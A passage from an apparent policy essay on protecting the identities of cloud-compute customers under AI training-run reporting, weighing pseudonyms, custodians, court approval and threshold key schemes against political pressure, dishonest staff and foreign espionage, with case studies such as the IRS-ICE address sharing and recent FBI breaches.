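A small firm has more to gain from a code, because dozens of companies may rent a few hundred chips each, so a larger competitor couldn't identify it from its figures alone. Lawmakers could exempt small firms instead of giving them codes. A 2025 California law, for example, put its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company can train a powerful model if investors pay for the chips, and an exemption based on revenue could cover that company too.

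Researchers usually publish their results eventually, so many need secrecy only until then. They might also avoid a controversial project if officials could see their names beside unusual figures. Regulators could reduce both worries by keeping the reports confidential, if researchers trusted them to do so.

Foreign customers have the best claim to a pseudonym. Named reporting would identify them to another country's government before anyone suspected them of anything, and they would have few ways to object. Some might move to providers elsewhere, leaving the regulator with less information than before. However, a pseudonym wouldn't replace the identity checks that export controls require.

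One compromise would be to name customers above 10^26 operations, whom outsiders could often recognise anyway, and use codes for the rest. But Customer 217 might be below that threshold when its growth first attracted attention, so the regulator would still need a way to unmask it.

To make their case, supporters of naming every customer would have to show that waiting for names had caused investigations to fail and that faster unmasking wouldn't have solved the problem. They would also have to show that the regulator could protect the names and that few customers would leave. A trial year with codes would provide some of this evidence. If the regulator had good reason to unmask 200 of the 300 customers, the codes would be mostly a nuisance, but if it needed only 10 names, reporting everyone by name would have disclosed the other 290 for no purpose.

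## Political pressure, capture and dishonest staff

The people best placed to misuse an unmasking key are those legally allowed to use it, whether they act on a superior's orders or for their own reasons. An employee who sells a customer's name has to hide the sale from her employer, so requiring a second approver or keeping a good log can make it harder. A minister who wants the name can give the order openly inside the department, so the only safeguard is someone who can safely refuse him.

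### The tax agency's addresses

A recent American dispute shows how such an order can get past a legal review. In 1976, Congress restricted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayers' information, after the Nixon White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list". Another agency can still get a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation, but its head or inspector general must ask in writing, giving the taxpayer's name and address and specific reasons for the request. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the answer.

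In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made three requests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) follows them through the agencies' own emails, and refers to the IRS officials by initials:

- In February, ICE asked for addresses, Social Security numbers and other details of about 700,000 people. P.W. oversaw the legal review, and the IRS refused.
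- In June, ICE asked about more than 7 million people. By then the two agencies had signed an agreement on sharing addresses, over which the acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, had resigned, according to Fortune (2025). A.D. oversaw this review, and the IRS refused again.
- Later in June, ICE asked for 1.28 million addresses. A.D. told colleagues to send nothing until he approved. Officials at the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told them to ask A.M. instead, who approved the request the same day.

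On 7 August the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses, just under 4% of those ICE had requested. ICE had claimed that a single employee was personally and directly engaged in all of the more than one million investigations behind its request.

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that for 42,695 of the addresses, the IRS compared only the person's name and taxpayer number with its own records. ICE was supposed to supply an address too, but an appeals court quoted in Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* said that "any random five or nine digits" in that field would do. The IRS later admitted that some of ICE's entries contained phrases such as "Unknown Address", and estimated that fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people had incomplete addresses in ICE's file.

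Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly restricted further sharing on 21 November 2025, three and a half months after the disclosure. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" (Fortune, 2026). That same month, a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses, which it had already had for six months.

The government has won one of the three cases so far. The D.C. Circuit appeals court held in February 2026 that the agreement between the agencies was probably lawful as written. But in September it upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order because the IRS had probably carried out the agreement unlawfully. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure handled millions of records without reviewing them individually, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The government's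 appeal in the Massachusetts case is still open. In October the judges sounded doubtful about its legal argument, Manganis (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The IRS's lawyers did their job twice, but the safeguard failed because their superiors could choose another reviewer. A registry office inside a compute regulator would have the same weakness. The law could name the approving official, give her a fixed term, and forbid anyone to reassign requests sent to her. If she refused a request, the regulator could appeal to a judge, who would see her reasons. The law should also require separate reasons for each code, so nobody could ask for all 300 names in one letter.

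Kollar-Kotelly's order also requires the IRS to notify the court before it discloses more addresses, which it may do under seal. The appeals judges thought this reasonable because an unlawful disclosure is so hard to undo, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. A compute regulator could have a similar, permanent duty. If it had to notify a judge three days before each unmasking, the judge could stop a doubtful one without having to approve all the others.

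### Subpoenas for the names of critics

When private companies hold the names, the government has to request them from someone outside government. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has used administrative subpoenas to ask technology companies who runs accounts that criticise or track immigration enforcement. These subpoenas need a judge's approval only if the company refuses to comply. Users often learn of a demand only if the company tells them, as the ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them* points out. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, represents several of the users.

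DHS sent hundreds of such subpoenas, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Daily Beast's *DHS Orders Tech Giants to Unmask Anti-ICE Accounts*. Some companies complied, while others warned the users and gave them 10 to 14 days to go to court.

EFF has published a list with 15 entries, most of them about a single subpoena. The companies behaved very differently:

- T-Mobile disclosed data about a Minnesota journalist and others on the day DHS asked for it.
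- PayPal and Venmo took 13 days to disclose data about a racial-justice organisation.
- Google took 37 days to disclose a student's data. EFF (2026) complains in an open letter that it never gave him a chance to object, although it promises users advance notice. A year later, Google objected to a demand about YouTube channels that had covered a protest.
- Reddit questioned or objected to several demands, and DHS withdrew four of them.

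The user went to court in six entries. DHS withdrew its demand in five, and the list gives no outcome for the sixth. The list shows that the outcome can depend heavily on which company has the user's name, but it can't show how often companies comply, because most subpoenas become public only if the company warns the user or counts them in a report.

Withdrawing a subpoena protects the user but prevents a ruling that later users could rely on. Some users negotiated more protection. DHS withdrew its demands about Montco Community Watch, which posts alerts about ICE in Pennsylvania, after both sides had argued the case. In the *Order granting stipulation for dismissal* (2026), DHS agreed not to issue new administrative demands about the same or very similar posts. A retired man who had emailed criticism to a federal prosecutor got no such assurance. His lawyers allege in the ACLU's *Notice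 of Dismissal* (2026) that DHS habitually issues groundless subpoenas and withdraws them when somebody objects.

After withdrawing a subpoena, the government can still try to get the same information through a grand jury, which works in secret. In March 2026 DHS withdrew a subpoena about the Reddit user "Tired_Thumb", and Sullum (2026) reports that federal prosecutors then used a grand jury to seek information about the same account. The Intercept (2026), which obtained the new subpoena, reported that Reddit had until 14 April to respond. The ACLU claims that prosecutors have since issued dozens like it, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim, and a judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

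If a compute regulator expected to lose before the unmasking judge, it could withdraw its request and ask a prosecutor to subpoena the cloud provider instead. The law should make officials tell any later judge or grand jury about earlier attempts to get the same name, and should specify which statutes they may use. In seven of EFF's 15 entries, officials relied on a customs law, although the accounts had posted about politics and immigration enforcement.

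Cloud customers have a weaker legal claim to secrecy than these users, because the US Constitution protects anonymous political speech much more strongly than a company's purchases. But a customer who can pay for thousands of chips can also afford lawyers, so a warning may be more useful to it than to a student.

### A custodian that protects a powerful company

A custodian or authoriser can also fail by refusing a legitimate request. Suppose the army uses customer 217's models, or its owner is close to the president. The custodian might find fault with every request to unmask it until the training run had ended.

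Governments have spared large companies before. In 2012 the British bank HSBC paid the United States $1.9 billion over money-laundering failures but escaped prosecution. Four years later, Republican staff of a House committee reported that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, because the leaders feared that charges would harm the financial system. That fear may have been reasonable, and a government could make the same argument for sparing a developer that many other companies depend on.

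Dividing the power to unmask customers can make this problem better or worse. Suppose each institution independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of coming under the influence of somebody who wants a particular result. An institution under that influence will refuse an honest request or grant an improper one, whichever the person wants.

| Who must agree | Chance of blocking an honest request | Chance of granting an improper one |
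|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Two institutions, each with half of the record | 19% | 1% |
| Any three of five key holders | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| A court and any two of four others | 10% | 0.5% |

With a split record, either institution can block a request, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it takes three holders to unmask a customer and three to block a request. The court's veto gives the best protection against improper unmasking, but a friend on the court could shield customer 217 as easily as a friend running a single custodian could. A right of appeal would reduce that risk. So would a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal, because the regulator can appeal a refusal but can do little about an unanswered request.

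A right of appeal doesn't help if the regulator never asks to unmask a customer. Pseudonyms help because an analyst who sees only "customer 217" can't easily favour a particular company. The law could also add an automatic trigger, such as a letter to every customer whose computing grows tenfold without a declared training run. Officials would have to record their reasons for skipping a letter.

### Staff who sell, leak or snoop

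Misuse by individual employees is common enough to be well documented. At Coinbase, criminals bribed customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' names, addresses and identity documents. Coinbase told the state of Maine that the breach affected 69,461 people and began on 26 December 2024. It caught and dismissed some of the workers in the following months, but realised that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the criminals demanded $20 million on 11 May 2025.

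Natalie Edwards was a senior adviser at FinCEN, which keeps a register of company owners and receives banks' confidential reports of suspicious payments. Starting in October 2017, she gave a BuzzFeed journalist thousands of pages of these reports and related files. About a dozen articles drew on them, which revealed that somebody was leaking. Police arrested her a year after the first leak, and a judge later sentenced her to six months in prison.

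Charles Littlejohn, who worked for the IRS through a contractor, began copying Donald Trump's tax returns in 2018 and later took data on thousands of the richest Americans. He ran broad searches that hid whose records he wanted, and uploaded the files to a private website to avoid the system that flagged large downloads. About two years later, the public learned from the New York Times that somebody had obtained Trump's returns. Prosecutors charged Littlejohn in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. The IRS eventually counted more than 400,000 affected taxpayers, most of them businesses.

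Many police officers misuse databases in a different way, by looking up people they know. Minnesota's legislative auditor examined a year of searches in the state's driving-licence records and reported in 2013 that more than half of the police users may have made improper searches. The auditor looked for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for the same person, so some of those officers probably had good reasons. One clear case of misuse emerged when Anne Rasmusson, a former officer, asked the state who had opened her record. In about four years, 104 officers had opened it 425 times.

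In all these cases, the full extent of the misuse became clear only after a blackmailer, a journalist or a victim got involved. The logs existed, but a support worker may open dozens of records a day, and the improper look-ups were hidden among the ordinary ones. If a compute regulator asked for only ten names a year, an eleventh look-up would stand out to anyone who read the log.

The Edwards and Littlejohn cases also show that criminal penalties don't deter everyone. Neither man nor woman sold the data, and both said the public ought to see it. An official who thinks the public should know about customer 217's training run may accept the risk of prison. A protected way to report wrongdoing to an outside auditor might satisfy some of these officials. It would also help an official in A.D.'s position, who could report that his superiors had gone around him.

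### A second approver

The simplest defence against a dishonest employee is to require two people for every look-up. If one officer in 200 would sell a name, two officers chosen at random would both be dishonest in about one case in 40,000. But friends and colleagues are not a random pair, and Coinbase's attackers bribed more than one worker. The two officers should therefore work for different managers, and software should choose the second from a rota.

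A second approver can prevent misuse but doesn't detect it. If she approves whatever her colleague sends, nobody will notice until something else goes wrong. She also can't stop an official from leaking a name that he received lawfully. She helps against an order from above only if the person giving it can't replace her the way the Treasury replaced A.D. with A.M.

### Telling the customer

A customer usually knows better than any auditor whether an unmasking was justified. If customer 217 learns that the regulator obtained its name on suspicion of a secret training run, the customer can prove that it was running a popular chatbot. It can also complain if its name has reached a competitor.

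Warning customers before a disclosure protects them much better than telling them afterwards. The users who challenged DHS could do so because the companies had warned them in time. If the notice had come six months later, they could still have sued, but ICE would already have known who they were. Where secrecy isn't essential, the regulator should therefore warn the customer first and accept a delay of a week or two.

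A shell company may ignore a notice, and a dishonest employee won't send one. The system can prevent the second problem by creating the notice automatically whenever somebody decrypts an entry, and storing it with an outside body that sends it on the due date. Customers should also be able to ask for a list of everyone who has opened their record, as Rasmusson did. If a judge can postpone the notice, each extension should expire unless the judge renews it, because temporary secrecy otherwise tends to become permanent.

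### Published counts

Annual figures can reveal a large change in how officials use their power, but they do little to expose a single act of favouritism. If the custodian unmasked 12 customers last year and 13 this year, nobody could tell from the totals that a minister had ordered the thirteenth.

A compute regulator should publish the number of codes as well as the number of requests, because a few requests can cover millions of people. ICE's three requests to the IRS covered about 9 million in total, with some overlap. The regulator should also publish how many requests the custodian refused, how many the regulator withdrew and how many succeeded after an earlier refusal. That last figure would have pointed directly to the trouble at the IRS. Companies can publish counts too, but according to EFF, only Reddit so far appears to list DHS subpoenas separately, with 21 in the second half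 of 2025.

With only 300 customers, very detailed figures could reveal which customer was unmasked. If the regulator reported one unmasking "at the request of the defence ministry, of a customer above 10^26 operations", an informed reader could probably name the company.

### Logs that outsiders can check

An ordinary log has to stay secret while an investigation is under way, so outsiders must trust whoever keeps it. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) proposed a partial solution in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, a design for American courts that issue secret surveillance orders. It relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. When a judge signs an order, she publishes

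commitment = H(order, r)

where H is again a one-way formula and r is a random number that she keeps secret. When she later reveals the order and r, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she hasn't changed a word.

Applied to customer 217, the log could work like this:

1. The judge signs the order and publishes its commitment, with the date on which the secrecy ends.
2. The custodian looks up the name and publishes a commitment to what it disclosed.
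3. The custodian adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the disclosure matches the judge's order.
4. On the date given, the judge opens her commitment. If she doesn't, everybody can see that it is overdue.

Frankle and colleagues also let judges add up their figures in encrypted form, so the public learns the total number of orders but not how many each judge issued.

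Such a log can expose a backdated order, a disclosure that goes beyond its order, or secrecy that has lasted too long. It can't show that the regulator lied to the judge or wanted the name for a bad reason. It would also miss an employee who copied the records without publishing anything.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes a design in which investigators can't decrypt anything without proof that an entry about it appears on a public log. Existing techniques can do this for messages encrypted after a warrant takes effect. Data encrypted earlier requires a form of witness encryption, in which a proof takes the place of a key, and nobody has made that practical yet. Identity records would need witness encryption, because the custodian stores them long before anyone suspects the customer.

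A threshold scheme is a less demanding substitute. Each key holder can check the public log and refuse to calculate a partial result until the order's commitment appears there. Similarly, in the anonymity network that Wagner and colleagues designed, the computer storing an encrypted address releases it only after receiving proof that the group has logged and approved the request. Three dishonest key holders could still skip the check, so this version relies on the holders' honesty, whereas Green and colleagues wanted to rely on mathematics. Wagner and colleagues also want police to lose their access if they abuse it. Key holders for compute reports could likewise stop answering a regulator that had broken the rules until a court cleared it.

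When two institutions each hold half of the record, as in the Chinese system for AI agents, the public log is complete only if both publish their commitments.

### How the arrangements compare

The table leaves out the providers' own lists except in the first row, because those exist under every arrangement.

| Arrangement | An improper order from above | One dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider keeps the names | The provider can refuse or warn the customer, but may comply the same day | Can sell up to 50 names, and the provider audits itself |
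| Regulating agency keeps them | Superiors can look for an official who will approve | Can reach all 300 names if the file is readable |
| A court must approve | The judge can refuse, but officials may find a route that avoids her | Depends on who stores the records |
| Independent custodian keeps them | The custodian can refuse until the government replaces its head | Can reach all 300 names if the file is readable |
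| Two institutions hold half each | Fails if the government directs both | Learns no names from the custodian's half |
| Any three of five holders decrypt | Fails if the government directs three | Learns nothing from one share |

The agency is the choice most vulnerable to political pressure, because the same chain of command seeks the customer's name and approves the request. The IRS case shows how quickly a reluctant official can be replaced. An independent custodian is better as long as its head is safe from dismissal, which members of the American privacy board were not.

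A threshold scheme whose holders don't share a superior protects the central file best against both kinds of misuse. This judgment is based on how such schemes work, not on experience, since neither American case involved one. The courts have been tested, with mixed results. Judges restrained the IRS, but only after it had disclosed 47,289 addresses. DHS gave up most of the subpoenas that users challenged in court, but prosecutors then pursued at least one of those users through a grand jury.

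A government can still subpoena the cloud provider, and a criminal can bribe its staff, however well the central file is protected. The rules about warning customers, giving a separate reason for each name and keeping public logs therefore have to cover the providers' own records as well as the central file.

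## Espionage, and what happens when a custodian is compromised

A foreign intelligence service can get the names without persuading or bribing anyone if it can break into a computer that holds them. Intruders have broken into computers at American agencies, telephone companies and courts. In all three cases they could have learned whom the authorities were investigating, which may be more useful to a spy than a list of customers.

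### What a foreign service would look for

Compute reporting would create two lists worth stealing. The customer list links the 300 codes to companies. The request list records which customers the regulator has asked about, when and why.

A spy who obtained the customer list would learn whose models to steal and where to find them, and might discover a military project. But outsiders can already guess some of the largest customers, and the list becomes less valuable once a company has released the model it was training.

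The request list is shorter and more dangerous. If a foreign intelligence service rents chips through three shell companies and learns that the regulator has asked about one of them, it can abandon that company and keep using the other two. In Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), the former Dutch police official John Fokker says that a foreign service that saw inside an FBI investigation could learn whom to cut ties with or bring home.

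Pseudonyms don't prevent this, because the service knows how many chips its own company rented and when. It can recognise the company in a stolen request list from those details alone.

Even searches of public information can reveal what the searcher is interested in. In November 2026, news organisations reported a break-in at an unclassified system that CIA analysts and others used to study news reports and social media. Security experts cited in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* warned that the analysts' searches could show which governments and military developments the United States was watching, and which it was neglecting.

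### The FBI's surveillance records

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in an unclassified system. The system stored personal details of people under investigation and records of whom surveillance targets had communicated with, but not what they said. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed targets' phone numbers. Justice Department officials classed it as a "major incident" on 23 March, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). That category covers breaches likely to harm national security and breaches that expose a significant amount of personal information.

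In its notice to Congress, the department didn't say who was responsible or exactly which data they had taken. The FBI had not disclosed how long the intruders may have had access (Thomas, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW had not independently confirmed.

The notice described the records as "returns from legal process", according to *Breach of FBI Surveillance System Considered a "Major Incident"* (Alger, 2026). Investigators had already received these records, so the checks on obtaining them could no longer protect them. A compute regulator would have the same weakness. Once it unmasks a customer, its own case files contain the name and the reasons for suspicion, however carefully someone else guards the encrypted register. The regulator should therefore keep unmasked names on a separate system and continue to use the codes in its emails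 and memos.

Like the FBI, the federal agency that investigates firearms and explosives offences lost such records that year, in an August ransomware attack. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, reports that the affected system held information about the targets of the agency's investigations.

### The telephone companies' wiretap systems

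In 2024 American investigators concluded that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into telephone companies around the world. The group reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and Nextgov/FCW reports that it could target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during their campaign. China denies involvement.

That November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the intruders had copied information subject to court-approved requests. The New York Times reported that they had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. China could use such a list to work out which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

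A White House official estimated in December 2024 that the intruders' campaign had been running for one to two years. Cisco, which makes network equipment, later reported that the group had kept its access in one case for more than three years. AT&T and Verizon have said their networks are now secure, but have published little that would let outsiders check. The full extent of the copying is still unknown.

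American law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, so they had systems that showed whom investigators were watching. If a compute law gave six cloud providers a channel for receiving unmasking orders, each would likewise hold part of the list of requests. A provider could reduce the risk by sending its log to the auditor and deleting its own copy of each order soon after answering it.

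Ordinary business records can also expose an investigation. In a separate theft, hackers stole logs of FBI agents' calls from AT&T. According to Fortune (2025), an FBI security team found that the logs could expose contact between numerous confidential sources and particular agents. If the compute regulator phoned customer 217's provider every day for a week, a foreign intelligence service that obtained the phone company's records might learn which provider to look at.

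### The courts' sealed files

A court that only approves unmaskings has no customer list, but it receives the regulator's evidence. American federal courts keep such evidence in an electronic filing system, along with sealed documents such as search warrants and indictments.

In January 2021 the courts' administrative office disclosed an apparent compromise of that system. The following year Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said that three hostile foreign actors had attacked it and that the breach dated from early 2020.

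In August 2025, the office acknowledged further attacks. Politico reported that the intruders might have learned the identities of confidential informants in several court districts. According to the New York Times, investigators found evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Some of the searches concerned criminal cases against people with Russian or Eastern European surnames, which suggests the intruders wanted to know whom the authorities were pursuing. The courts have not said how many sealed documents the intruders copied or how long they had access.

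After the 2021 disclosure, courts began accepting the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a portable drive, and storing them on computers with no network connection. Politico reported that the 2025 intruders still exploited weaknesses the courts had known about since 2020. Replacing a system that thousands of lawyers use every day takes years, but a compute court with ten applications a year could handle all of them on paper from the start.

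### Employees as targets

In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen personal data on almost all FBI agents and on job applicants to the bureau. It offered a sample covering about 5,000 agents, which appeared to contain names, home addresses, Social Security numbers, assignments and, in some cases, relatives' names. Reuters matched the details of at least ten people but could not establish where the data came from (*Hackers claim to have breached FBI, stolen data on thousands of employees*, Otago Daily Times). FBI director Kash Patel later said the breach had occurred on a platform managed by an outside vendor (*FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*, KSL).

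*Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the exposed staff include analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official quoted in TechCentral.ie's *FBI probes cyberattack tied to third party jobs portal*, expects foreign services to use the data to target employees and their families, but in the short term she worries more about physical harm from criminals. In an earlier case in Mexico, a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel tracked an FBI official, and the cartel used what he found to intimidate and kill potential sources, the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025.

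An independent compute custodian might have a dozen employees, with only two or three of them able to open an identity record. A foreign intelligence service that stole the personnel files would know whom to bribe or threaten. Those files therefore need nearly as much protection as the identity records, and the custodian shouldn't give them to an ordinary payroll or recruitment company without checking its security. Splitting the key also helps, because the service would have to bribe or threaten people at several institutions.

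### One store or six

With the invented 5% yearly risk for each store, six providers and one central store lose the same number of names on average, but the losses follow a very different pattern:

| | Six stores of 50 names | One store of 300 names |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of names stolen in a year | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 26% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one theft in ten years | 95% | 40% |
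| Average number of customers exposed within ten years | 120 | 120 |
| Chance that all 300 are exposed within ten years | 0.4% | 40% |

If every stolen name did the same harm, the two arrangements would do equal harm on average. But a complete list is probably worth more than six times as much to a foreign intelligence service as a partial one, because it also reveals which companies are not training large models. If each name did twice as much harm when stolen as part of a complete list, the central store's yearly risk of theft would have to be 2.5% or lower for it to do no more harm than the six stores.

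But the first leak, whatever its size, could lead customers to move abroad or lawmakers to end the scheme. The chance of a leak would then matter more than the number of names leaked, and the six stores would be the worse choice.

A central store might be better defended. If its yearly risk were 1%, it would lose three names a year on average instead of 15. But it would attract more attempts. Suppose a foreign service can make six serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. If the names are spread across six providers and it tries each provider once, the figures in the table still apply. If one store has all the names, the service can make all six attempts there. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, and the average loss is about 79 names a year. To get the yearly risk back to 5%, the central store would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to less than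 0.9%, which is about a sixth of the chance at a provider.

The six providers also aren't as independent as the table assumes, since one group, Salt Typhoon, got into at least nine American telephone companies. A readable central store would add to the providers' losses instead of replacing them, because thieves who attack the providers for their AI models would still find customers' names in the providers' systems.

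Governments have more choice about where to keep the request list. In the example with five key holders, the regulator sends its evidence to the other four, so five institutions have a complete copy. If each copy has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 23%, compared with 5% if only the regulator had one. Splitting the key this way protects the customer list but makes the request list easier to steal. The holders could reduce that risk by reading the evidence on paper or on an offline device and returning it once they have decided.

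### Replacing the keys and codes

A custodian that discovers an intruder should stop all look-ups and find out what the intruder obtained. Its next step depends on the answer. For a 3-of-5 scheme with an encrypted central file, the main possibilities are:

| What the intruder has | What the intruder can read | What the custodian can do |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted file | No names yet | Encrypt the records under a new key and destroy the old one |
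| One or two key shares | No names | Have the holders renew their shares and destroy the old ones |
| The whole key | No names yet | Create a new key, encrypt the records again and destroy every copy of the old file |
| The file and the whole key | All 300 names | Replace the key and the codes, and warn the customers |

Renewing the shares doesn't help once a thief has three of them, because the key itself stays the same. Keeping the key on a device with no network connection makes it more likely that an intruder gets only the encrypted file, and the custodian can respond to that theft before any names get out. An offline key can't protect names the regulator has already received.

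New codes make it harder for a thief to follow a known customer through later reports. But if customer 217 used exactly 6,000 chips on March 31 and a new customer 904 used exactly 6,000 on April 1, a reader can guess that they are the same company. Changing every code on the same day helps hide mid-sized customers but does little to hide the largest.

Changing a customer's code also prevents the regulator from adding up that customer's operations across the old and new codes. Suppose customer 217 performs 6 × 10^25 operations under its old code and 5 × 10^25 under its new one. Neither figure reaches the 10^26 threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The custodian could keep a private note linking the two codes until the training run ends, and alert the regulator if the total crosses the threshold. It should then destroy the note, since a thief could use it to match the new code to the old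 one.

If someone steals the secret number that providers use to compute shared codes, the providers have to choose a new number and recompute all the codes. The thief could still identify the customers in any old reports he had copied.

An intruder may also shut the custodian down. Greig reports that in October 2026 hackers took down a platform that all the US federal bankruptcy courts use. If that happened to the custodian, the regulator could lose much of the 30 days it has to deal with customer 217. The law should therefore let a judge order the cloud provider to disclose the customer's name during an outage. This fallback needs the same standard of evidence as the normal procedure, because officials might want an outage if it made names easier to get.

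### What nobody can undo

The custodian can replace a stolen key, but any names the thief has already learned remain exposed. Kaiser told TechCentral.ie that a list of FBI employees stolen in 2016 still occasionally circulates online.

Some of the information becomes less sensitive with time. A competitor gains little from the dates of a training run once the model is on sale. Old requests may stay sensitive for longer, because they show what makes the regulator suspicious. If every request on the list followed a tenfold rise in computing use, a foreign intelligence service would know to expand its own projects more slowly.

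After a theft, the custodian should warn customers quickly so that they can protect their models and staff. If the regulator is secretly investigating a customer, the warning could reveal the investigation. But the thief already has the request list and may be working for that customer, so a judge who allowed the secrecy should reconsider it.

Deleting names sooner leaves fewer to steal. Suppose 60 of the 300 customers leave each year and 60 new ones replace them. After ten years, the custodian's file would contain 900 names if it never deleted any, but only 360 if it deleted each name a year after the customer left. Early deletion would also shorten the request list. At ten requests a year, the list would grow to 100 entries in ten years, but only 20 if the regulator deleted each one after two years.

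Accident investigators may need a name long after the custodian has deleted it, and auditors may want to re-examine an old request. The custodian could keep older records on paper or on an offline disk in a vault, where a network intruder couldn't reach them. It would also have to remove the deleted names from its ordinary backups.

### Copied now, decrypted later

A thief who copies an encrypted file can keep it until he gets hold of the key. Suppose the file has a 5% chance of theft each year and the key has a 1.1% chance, the earlier figure for a 3-of-5 scheme with a common cause. If the custodian uses the same key for ten years, these are the chances over the whole period, assuming that the two thefts are independent:

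- Thieves get the file: 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%
- They get the key: 1 − 0.989^10 = about 11%
- They get both: 0.40 × 0.11 = about 4%

Now suppose the custodian encrypts the records under a new key every January and destroys the old one. A thief then needs the file and the key from the same year. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.011, or about 0.06% a year. Over ten years it is about 0.6%, roughly a seventh of the risk without planned key destruction.

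This works only if every copy of the old key is gone, including those in backups. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the custodian needs only three of the five holders to delete their old shares, because the two remaining shares reveal nothing about the key.

Destroying the key doesn't help if somebody can later calculate it. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in ElGamal encryption, which the earlier example of threshold decryption used. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first general standards for encryption that should resist such computers, but methods for splitting keys for these newer systems among several holders are less mature. The register is also small enough for the custodian to keep the encrypted file offline, where an intruder on its network can't copy it.

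### Intruders nobody has noticed

Salt Typhoon's long stay suggests that a custodian shouldn't wait for an alarm before changing its keys. If 5% of stores suffer a break-in each year and each intruder stays for 18 months, about 7% of stores have an intruder at any time. Changing the key every year locks out anyone who only copied the old one, even if the custodian never knew about the theft, but it doesn't stop an intruder who still has access from copying the new key.

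An intruder who can't copy the key might still be able to use it by making the custodian's system open entries. Limiting how many entries can be opened would reduce the damage. If the device that holds the key opened at most 20 entries a year, an intruder who had access for 18 months could get 30 names, or a tenth of the list. A regulator that made ten requests a year would never reach the limit, and in a crisis, a judge and an extra key holder could raise it.

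The device itself has to do the counting, because an intruder who controls the ordinary software could change a counter there. The count also lets the auditor detect misuse. If the device has opened 14 entries and judges have signed only 13 orders, somebody has opened one without permission. The limit probably reduces the harm by less than nine-tenths, though, because the intruder would choose the 30 customers that interested him most.

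The custodian could also add a few invented companies to the customer file as decoys, each with a working email address that appears nowhere else. If a stranger writes to one of these addresses, somebody has probably read the file. A careful foreign intelligence service might never contact a decoy, so a lack of messages wouldn't prove the file was safe.

### Records that point to the wrong customer

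Intruders can change records as well as copy them. If an intruder replaces the name in one customer's entry with another customer's name, the regulator will question the wrong company while the one it is looking for finishes its training run. A foreign intelligence service could also use a false entry to prompt an investigation of a company that competes with one from its own country.

In November 2026 the FBI began investigating an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, a database police across the country use to check for fugitives and stolen property. The extent of the problem was not immediately clear, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). A former FBI official quoted in WPXI's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026) worried less about stolen information than about whether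 the hackers could "compromise the accuracy" of records that officers rely on. The following month, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were most likely behind recent intrusions at the FBI and the CIA, according to Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). None of these reports mentions anyone altering a record.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent false entries. Anyone can encrypt a name with the public key, so an intruder can create an entry that decrypts correctly but names the wrong company. Key holders compare a fingerprint with the court order, but this won't catch the false entry if the intruder substituted it before the judge signed the order.

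The custodian can guard against an intruder altering its records by taking precautions when it files each one. The provider digitally signs the customer's details, and the custodian sends an outside auditor a fingerprint of the complete entry, including the customer's code. When the regulator asks about a customer, the key holders check the entry against the auditor's fingerprint before they decrypt it. An intruder would then have to alter both the custodian's and the auditor's records without anyone noticing.

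The regulator should still treat a decrypted name as a lead until a second record confirms it. It could ask the named company for its cloud bills, which would show whether the company had rented the chips in the report. An innocent company could clear itself within a day, and the mismatch between the bills and the report would alert the custodian to a possible intruder.

### Destroying the key on purpose

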